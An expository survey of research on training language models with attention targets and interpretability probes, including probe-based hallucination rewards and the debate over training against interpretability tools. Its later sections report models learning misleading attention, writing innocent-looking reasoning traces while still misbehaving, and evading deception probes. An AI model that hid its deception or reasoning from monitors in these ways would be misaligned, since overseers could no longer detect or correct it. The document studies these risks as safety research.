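Most of the improvement comes from ordinary distillation, and pruning adds about two to three points. In programming, pruning questions and responses added a similar amount. The choice of which tokens to remove seems to matter, since removing the same number at random lowered scores on two of the three mathematics tests and raised them slightly on the third. Removing the tokens to which a model assigned the lowest probability helped a little on the two easier tests, but did no better than random removal on olympiad problems.

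### Attention in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it doesn't tell the model where it should have looked. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, add a term for that. They record the model's attention when it writes a response, averaged over the heads of the last layer. During the update they compare this recorded pattern, p_old, with the current one, p_θ:

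> L = L_RL + λ · average over t of [ A · JSD( p_θ,t ‖ p_old,t ) ]

A is the response's advantage and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the response earned a high reward, A is positive, and the loss falls when the current attention stays close to the recorded pattern. If A is negative, the loss falls when the two patterns move apart. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so moving away from a bad pattern can reduce the loss only by a limited amount.

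At the start of an update, the current and recorded attention patterns are identical, so the divergence between them and its gradient are both zero. The new term therefore has no effect until other parts of the loss have changed the model. For successful responses, it preserves a pattern of attention more than it strengthens one.

Li, Qu and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images and videos. It beat GRPO alone on all eight image tests and six of seven video tests. On V\*, which asks about small details in large images, the original model scored 70.7, GRPO lowered this to 68.6 and the attention term raised it to 73.3. On questions about charts, the scores were 84.0, 81.7 and 86.4. About half of the method's advantage over GRPO on these two tests therefore comes from reversing the drop that GRPO caused.

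They also ran a 32-billion-parameter teacher on the student's responses and trained the student to match the teacher's attention as well as its output probabilities. Adding the attention target raised the V\* score from 68.1 to 72.3 and improved seven of the eight image scores. The method averages attention over heads, so the two models didn't need the same number of heads.

Yang and colleagues then tried the reward-based loss on newer Qwen models, with different training data, and applied it only to attention on the image. The table shows averages over seven visual tests.

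| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with reinforced attention | 46.1 | 57.3 |
| GRPO with the best response's attention | 49.4 | 59.5 |

In this test, the original attention term made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which judges seeing and reasoning together. If a model looked at the right part of an image but then made an arithmetic mistake, the loss would push it away from an attention pattern it should have kept.

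Their alternative, in the last row, only pulls attention towards a target. For each question, the target is the image attention pattern of the response with the highest reward, or the shortest such response if several are tied. Training pulls the image attention of below-average responses towards this pattern, more strongly for those with lower advantages. The quality of the target matters. A version that covered all tokens, not just those of the image, averaged 47.9 with the smaller model, but only 45.5, below GRPO alone, when its target came from a randomly chosen response. The results come from a single random seed, and the tests don't show whether text-only reasoning would benefit.

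### Attention as a guide to which tokens matter

Attention weights can also determine how much each token of a response counts in training. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses them to divide the reward among tokens, without training the weights themselves towards a target.

The researchers sort a model's heads by how far back they look on average. Heads that look nearby show a repeating pattern in which attention stays local within a phrase and reaches further back when a new phrase begins. Heads that look far back concentrate on a few tokens, which later text keeps consulting. The paper calls these anchors and measures the influence of token s as

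> FAI_s = average attention to s from tokens 10 to 100 places later, over the far-looking heads

In the pens trace, 72 would probably score high. Anchors resemble the sentences that Hartman and colleagues deleted to make traces harder to learn from. To check that anchors matter, Li, Dong and colleagues replaced single tokens in solutions to 70 problems and let the model continue. The new text shared 53% of its content words with the original when the replaced token was high-scoring, and 63% when it was low-scoring.

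The method multiplies the advantage of the chosen tokens by 1.5. An anchor often comes soon after the start of a new phrase, where the model has more freedom in what to write next, so when the words just before an anchor largely determined it, some of the bonus goes to the token that introduced the phrase. If the one correct attempt out of 16 at the pens problem has an advantage of 3.9, an anchor in it would get about 5.8.

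With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model and responses of up to about a thousand tokens, plain GRPO averaged 39.4% on five mathematics tests. Boosting anchors and phrase openings together raised this to 43.2%. Boosting random tokens gave 39.6%, and boosting tokens the model was uncertain about gave 40.1%. Boosting the 40% of tokens with the lowest anchor scores reduced the average to 33.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the gain was 2.5 points.

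These controls make the result more convincing than most in this area. The random boost shows that larger updates alone don't help, and the low-scoring tokens show that attention helps identify where the reasoning is decided. Neither control shows that the model should attend differently.

### When the teacher has seen the solution

*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (September 2026) adds an attention target to self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt evaluates the student model's own text. Arib and colleagues reason that if the solution changes what the copy predicts next, it should also change which earlier steps the copy attends to.

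But the teacher can look at the solution too, and the student has no such text. The two attention patterns therefore cover different positions. The method drops the teacher's attention to the solution and rescales the rest:

> ã_i = a_i / Σ_j a_j, with i and j running only over positions the student can see

Suppose the teacher puts 0.5 of its attention on the solution, which the student can't see, and 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 on three tokens that the student can see. The last three weights add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives a target of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first token still gets twice as much attention as the second.

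Arib and colleagues prove that, among all patterns on the visible tokens, the rescaled one is closest to the teacher's full attention by the divergence they use. In the example, it is still 0.22 away, out of a possible 0.69, because it leaves out half of the teacher's attention. The proof makes the rescaling a natural choice but can't show that it is good for learning. The target would be the same if the teacher had almost ignored the three visible tokens, putting 0.99 of its attention on the solution and only 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 on them.

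Like *Reinforced Attention Learning*, the method averages over the heads of the last layer. The full loss is

> L = L_tokens + 0.5 · average over t of JSD( ã_teacher,t ‖ a_student,t )

L_tokens is the usual self-distillation loss. The teacher stays frozen at the student's starting parameters. Training took 200 steps on problems from OpenThoughts, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026 and on HMMT 2025, with twelve attempts per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens.

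| Qwen3 model | Before training | Tokens only | Tokens and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 28.75 | 29.04 | 34.02 |
| 4 billion | 46.80 | 42.36 | 50.76 |
| 8 billion | 47.57 | 49.45 | 55.42 |

Adding the attention target gave the best average at every size. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it also kept training responses between 1,000 and 1,600 tokens, whereas they had grown longer under token-only training. The student's use of words such as "wait" and "maybe" rose by only 4%. Each token took longer to process, but there were so many fewer tokens that the run took 5.3 hours instead of 8.0.

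### How much of the gain comes from attention?

The largest gain over token-only training was 8.40 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model. More than half of that gain comes from token-only training having lowered the model's score by 4.44 points. Compared with the untrained model, the gain was 3.96 points.

The baseline might also have done better with the settings of Zhao, Xie and colleagues, who allowed training responses only an eighth as long and stopped their main comparison after 100 steps. Arib and colleagues' token-only run began to decline steadily after roughly that point. Token-only training and the attention method capped large token losses differently, but this does not explain the gain. Giving token-only training the attention method's cap changed its average for the smallest model only from 29.04 to 29.09.

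The results also depend on the limit on answer length. The attention method led token-only training by 8.40 points when answers were limited to 16,384 tokens, but by only 5.81 when the limit was about 38,000. The test with the higher limit left out the untrained model, which may have the most to gain from it. Zhao, Xie and colleagues measured the untrained 4-billion-parameter model at 61.2% on three of the four contests. On the same three, Arib and colleagues measured it at about 45%, and the attention-trained version at about 49%. Different length limits are the most likely reason the two scores for the untrained model differ. Some of the attention-trained model's gain over the untrained model may therefore come from finishing within 16,384 tokens, and that part could disappear under a higher limit. Kaur and colleagues found this effect with ordinary self-distillation.

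Other experiments with the smallest model help to separate the parts of the method:

| Training, 1.7 billion parameters | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75 |
| Tokens only | 29.04 |
| Attention only | 30.97 |
| Both, hidden attention moved to the question | 31.39 |
| Both, hidden attention moved to the question and shuffled | 32.15 |
| Both, visible attention rescaled | 34.02 |

Training on attention alone raised the score about two points over the untrained model, and the combination raised it by more than the sum of the two separate gains. The four contests have only about 120 problems in total, so a two-point difference is weak evidence by itself.

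The shuffled version randomizes only part of the target. Suppose that in the example above, the first two visible tokens belong to the question and the third to the student's own text. Instead of rescaling all three, one could divide the missing 0.5 between the question tokens in proportion to the teacher's attention, making the target 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05. Shuffling the added amounts would give 0.47, 0.48 and 0.05. Training on this partly random target still scored three points above token-only training, and slightly above the unshuffled version, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on getting the pattern exactly right. Shuffling the entire target, as Stacey and colleagues did with human highlights, would be a stricter test.

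The attention term may mainly keep the student's attention close to its starting pattern. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model the student started from. In the run with 4 billion parameters, the divergence between the student's attention and the target averaged 0.0055 over the first 20 steps, less than 1% of its maximum. The student's attention was already almost identical to the teacher's, even though only the teacher had seen the solution. Averaging over heads could, however, hide larger differences in single heads. Keeping attention near its starting pattern would help to explain why response lengths and hesitation words barely changed. One could test this by taking the target from a frozen copy that has not seen the solution and comparing the results.

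More attention supervision gave worse results. Raising its weight in the loss from 0.5 to 2 lowered the average from 34.02 to 31.82. Matching the last two layers instead of only the last gave 32.54, and matching the last three gave 31.04. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern with images, where supervising the top 4 or 8 layers did worse than supervising only the last, and supervising 16 or more did much worse. Arib and colleagues suggest that the last layer is most closely tied to the next token. A wrong target can also do the least damage there, since no later layer uses its output.

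Three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had average scores between 50.8 and 51.0, so the method's score looks stable, but the repeats didn't include token-only training. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family, whose members share a design and much of their training.

### The cost of keeping the weights

Computing an attention loss requires the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't keep. For a sequence of n tokens, each head has an n × n matrix of weights. At 8,192 tokens that is 67 million numbers, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each, so a layer with 32 heads would need 4.3 gigabytes. Programs such as FlashAttention avoid storing the whole matrix by working through it in small blocks. They add each block's contribution to the head's output and then discard the block's weights.

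Developers have found several ways around the problem, each with a drawback. Li, Qu and colleagues switched the last layer of their model to a slower implementation that does store the weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recompute only the weights they need from the model's saved internal states. Li, Dong and colleagues keep a second copy of the model with ordinary attention, run it once over each finished response, and update its parameters after every training step. They read the attention weights from five layers in the middle of the network. The extra run adds little time, because writing the response took hundreds or thousands of runs, but the copy takes up memory.

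Measuring attention is easier than training on it, because a loss that changes attention also has to send gradients back through the weights. Arib and colleagues found that supervising a single layer raised the update time per token from 0.07 to 0.12 milliseconds. *CAT* averages over every head and layer, which is manageable for short arithmetic questions but would take far more compute for long traces.

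The attention matrix grows with the square of the sequence length. At 32,768 tokens, a layer with 32 heads would need 69 gigabytes, which is most of the memory of a current training processor. A custom program could in principle compute the divergence block by block, as FlashAttention computes the attention output.

None of these experiments trained the attention of a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The students in *Learning to Focus* had at most 3 billion, and those of Yang and colleagues at most 4 billion. It is therefore unknown whether larger models, which may already direct their attention well, would benefit. The choice of the last layer and the weight of 0.5 also come from tests on small models, and Arib and colleagues compared the settings on the same contests they used for their reported results. Long training responses are also untested. Those for the student that benefited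 from the attention target averaged at most 1,600 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models write for hard problems.

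## What optimisation does to the explanation itself

When a developer trains a model to make its explanations look a certain way, the loss can fall because the model's behaviour has changed or because only the explanation has changed. Ferreira and colleagues found a mild case of the latter, in which training on human highlights changed top-layer attention but, by other measures, hardly changed which words the model relied on.

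### Two ways to quiet a detector

Suppose a detector reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output, and raises an alarm when it finds signs of deception. The alarm rate depends on two kinds of response:

> P(alarm) = P(deceptive) · P(alarm | deceptive) + P(honest) · P(alarm | honest)

If 20% of responses are deceptive and the detector catches 90% of them with no false alarms, the alarm rate is 18%. Training that penalises alarms could reduce that rate to 2% either by making deception rare or by leaving deception at 20% and reducing the share that the detector catches to 10%.

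"Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" (Pruthi et al., 2020) showed that a model can learn to display misleading attention weights while still using the information they hide. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that models penalised for suspicious reasoning traces can learn to write innocent-looking ones and keep misbehaving. Leaving the explanation out of the reward doesn't keep it accurate either. For example, rewarding a model for correct maze plans does nothing to keep its reasoning traces valid.

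How hard training pushes on the detector depends on how the score enters. Take a linear probe, a small classifier that computes its score s from the activations h as s = w · h. If the score is part of the loss, the program differentiates through the probe:

> ∂(λs)/∂θ = λ wᵀ ∂h/∂θ

This moves the activations away from the direction w, even if the text stays the same. The attention losses of the previous section act on the explanation in the same direct way. In reinforcement learning, the score affects only the advantage A of a response y:

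> gradient = E[ A · ∂ ln p_θ(y | x)/∂θ ]

A is a number here, so no term trains the model to write the same response with different activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, credits Taufeeque and colleagues with the proof. Training still applies indirect pressure by making responses that happen to escape the detector more likely.

### A probe as the reward

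In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes in this indirect way to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking for hallucinations takes a lot of work because a long answer can contain dozens of claims. Prasad and colleagues reasoned that a model's activations may indicate uncertainty about a claim even when its text doesn't.

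Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, answered about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, checked about five million claims in the answers and found 23% of them unsupported. It also graded Gemma's attempts to repair those claims. Four probes then learned to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations. One locates the claims in an answer, one estimates the probability that a claim is false, and the other two grade corrections and retractions.

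Training repeats the following steps, with a student that starts as a copy of Gemma:

1. The student answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of Gemma reads the answer. The first two probes run on the frozen copy's activations and flag claims that are false with an estimated probability of at least 70%.
3. In a separate prompt, the student makes 32 attempts to deal with a flagged claim. It can keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
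4. The frozen copy reads each attempt, and the matching probe estimates the probability that the attempt resolved the error. This estimate is the basis of the reward.
5. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

The frozen copy also judges, in text, whether an attempt is readable and specific. Vague attempts receive no reward, and neither do attempts that keep a flagged claim. Retractions receive about two thirds of the reward for corrections because they are easier. The probes cost roughly $3,800 to run over the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search as the judge.

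The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new questions. The paper's counts show where it comes from:

| | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained model, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after counting the effect of the repairs | 7.4 |

On its own, the trained model makes only 10% fewer false claims. The largest part of the reduction, 35 points, appears when the system inserts each repair into the answer and the model continues from there, apparently more carefully. The repairs themselves account for the remaining 13 points.

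Much of the reduction doesn't require training. With the same probes and one attempt per repair, it is about 31% for the untrained model and about 57% for the trained one. Fine-tuning on the repair data used for the probes gave a 39% reduction in a single run and did not improve the model's unaided answers. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, and the model hallucinated more.

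### Side effects

The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't hallucinate less by saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by about a point or less, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. However, these benchmarks may be too crude to reveal a loss. The test software gave the original model 23% on a mathematics test where Google reports 84%.

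About 3% of answers with inserted repairs went badly wrong. Typically, a mistaken repair near the start contradicted the question's premise, and the model then kept retracting whatever it wrote next.

Before training, the model kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none, because keeping a flagged claim never earned a reward. About 15% of flags are wrong, so the model withdraws or "corrects" roughly one true claim per answer. The 58% figure already counts these as new errors, but they show that the model learned to follow the probe's flags more than to reassess its own claims.

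### Did the probe still work?

The detection probe, reading each model's own activations, caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. This is a weak test, because the reward never depended on avoiding detection by that probe. The two repair probes supplied the reward, so training was more likely to make them unreliable. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 repairs, once from the trained model's activations and once from the frozen copy's. About 55% of the chosen repairs succeeded in each case, so the trained model's activations had not drifted in a way that misled the probes.

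The student could still have learned to write text that fools the probes regardless of the activations. Gemini's grades count against this, because they show the share of repairs that succeeded on a single attempt rising from 17% to 52%, so the student was getting better at the task as well as at earning the reward. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so neither the probes nor the grades would reveal mistakes that Gemini makes consistently.

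Several design choices may explain why the probes held up. The student can change the frozen copy's activations only through its text. The probes are small, which limits the odd patterns they can learn to reward, and the checks for readable and specific text block some of the remaining patterns. A KL penalty also keeps the student close to recent versions of itself. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that Taufeeque and colleagues found stronger KL and detector penalties made honest behaviour more likely in all four models they studied.

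The task probably helped too, because a model that doesn't know a fact can always withdraw the claim, which makes honesty an easy way to earn the reward. The same review contrasts this with an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded a model for the behaviour that the probe was meant to detect, so no honest strategy could earn the reward. The model learned to evade the probe. About 30% of the effect remained when the original model's activations were compared with the trained model's on identical text, so that part must have come from changed activations.

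### Changing the signal before training

Developers can also use interpretability earlier, when choosing what to train on. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, examines preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training on these pairs, here with a method called DPO, makes a model favour whatever distinguishes the chosen responses, which may include things nobody meant to reward.

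To find them, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and measured how much more often each group appeared in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Calling this difference u, they compared its average inside a cluster of similar examples B with its average elsewhere:

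> Δ = E[u | example in B] − E[u | example not in B]

A large positive Δ predicts that training will strengthen the concept in responses of that kind. Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used open dataset. The predicted changes explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the audit, which looks for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58.

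The audit found examples in Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. The audit also found narrower problems, including flattery in response to speculative physics and invented links on sensitive topics.

Once developers know about an unwanted concept, they can filter out the examples or words that carry it. They can put a request for the concept into the training prompts, so that the model has less reason to adopt it as a general habit. They can also apply a steering vector for the concept during training, or subtract a concept score from the reward. To see why these should work, write the ideal result of training with reward r and a KL penalty of strength β as

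> p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where p₀ is the original model. Suppose bold text adds 0.5 to the reward and β is 0.5. Training then makes a response with bold text e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely relative to an equally good plain one. Subtracting 0.5 for bold text removes this factor. The other methods aim for the same effect by making the concept already expected or by removing its link with preference.

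The calculation assumes that concepts are independent, but they often aren't. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, others such as emojis and tables usually declined too. For safety, subtracting a concept score worked best. It raised refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without a matching rise in unnecessary refusals. On average, the best intervention reduced each of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

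Training with a steering vector can make that vector less effective. When Bhalla and colleagues steered towards refusal on the chosen responses, the trained model responded less to the same vector afterwards. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker, but by a smaller amount. They suggest that because the data trained the model to comply, it learned to counteract the steering. Steering on the rejected responses instead, to account for the refusals that the data penalised, left a more usable vector. A filter avoids this risk because it is applied before training begins.

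### Should interpretability stay out of training?

Goodfire's work revived a dispute mostly about future models that could deliberately deceive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts also selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

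The case for keeping interpretability as an independent test is that behaviour alone can prove little about whether a model is honest. A deceptive model and an honest one may give the same answers whenever they expect someone to check, and may differ only in their activations. A developer who trains on that evidence may destroy it. The training would then appear to have worked, because the test would no longer detect deception even if the model were still deceptive. On this view, a better training signal isn't worth losing a test that nothing else can replace.

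Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers research on using model internals in training reasonable. He argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that people accept this when the measure is behaviour. Whether activations are a more fragile measure than behaviour is an empirical question. They might also capture goals that are hard to specify through behaviour alone, such as doing the right thing for the right reason. Current interpretability tools aren't reliable enough to serve as a decisive test, so he thinks there is more to gain from finding out which training methods break them. He worries less about a frozen probe than about one that developers keep retraining, because retraining could teach a model to avoid any representation a probe can read.

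*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the answer depends on whether the training signal can alter what the tool reads. Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but thinks the brain does something similar safely enough to be worth studying. In this account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. A belief that a friend is suffering can trigger an unpleasant reward, which changes what a person wants but doesn't directly rewrite the belief. In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes concedes that this separation isn't complete protection, because rewards can reinforce an existing plan that evades the detector, though they wouldn't directly create one. *Features as Rewards* has a partial separation of this kind, since training can't change the frozen copy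 but does change the text it reads.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes breaking each training update into concepts and letting developers choose which ones the model learns. Developers now train a model, test it, and adjust the data when they dislike the result, but each example teaches more than they intend. A model trained on arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech learns both arithmetic and pirate speech. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model still learns pirate speech another way, so Goodfire aims to redirect training instead of opposing it. To preserve an independent check, it proposes fast tools for training and slower, different ones for testing. Goodfire acknowledges that this proposal is untested and that most current tools share assumptions, so they could fail together. It also has a commercial interest, since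 it offers a platform for training models.

An experiment could test this disagreement. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same task, one of them with a penalty from an interpretability tool, and then use a second tool, kept out of training, to look for known cases of misbehaviour in both. If the second tool detects them equally well in both copies, training on the first tool has not removed the evidence that the second relies on. If it fails only on the penalised copy, the critics are right about that pair of tools. The test would be most informative on tasks where cheating is rewarded more than honesty.

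The unpenalised copy is essential because ordinary training can also break probes. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that, on one programming task, Taufeeque and colleagues' general deception probes fell from near-perfect accuracy to around or below chance even though the reward included no probe. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the change in the model's representations, and a new probe trained on that task still detected the cheating perfectly. This supports continuing the research, but it doesn't settle what would happen on tasks where honest solutions are much harder to find.

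### Training explanations to match behaviour

All these methods use an explanation to change a model's behaviour. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) instead tried to make a model's explanations of itself match what it already does. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, which are based on Llama 2.

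Doi and colleagues estimated the model's reasons by experiment. They hid each word w of an input x in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's own answer ŷ fell:

> I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

The word with the largest effect became the target. In "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, that word might be "hate". The model could explain its answer in three styles: naming the word, repeating the sentence with the word blanked out, or replacing the word so that the label changes, as in "I love waking up early". Because the targets are text, training on them avoids the second derivatives that make gradient targets computationally demanding.

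Doi and colleagues trained each model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 of its original training examples to limit forgetting. They counted an explanation as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of the larger model's explanations that were faithful before and after training on each style and task.

| Style | Sentiment of posts | Sentence pairs | News topics |
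|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Blank out the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Replace the word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Across both models, 15 of the 18 scores improved. Training on correct labels instead had little effect or made explanations less faithful. The scores remain low partly because one word often doesn't decide the answer. Blanking out even the word given in the constructed target changed the larger model's answer in only 30% of a sample of sentiment examples.

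On the sentiment task, improvement in one style of explanation carried over to others. A model that learned to name the important word also became better at blanking it out and replacing it, even though replacing a word means arguing against the original answer. Only naming transferred reliably to other tasks. Training on sentiment raised the naming score by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. Naming was also the only style that improved consistently when the model could use several words.

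The training also changed accuracy, which complicates the result. After learning to name important words, the larger model classified 59.7% of news items correctly, down from 81.5%, and 65.3% of sentence pairs, down from 81.4%. These are large drops, although Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. A less certain model may change its answer more easily whichever word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score even if its explanations were no better. Comparing how often blanking out a random word changes the answer before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from this effect. This is less of a concern for the sentiment results, because accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%.
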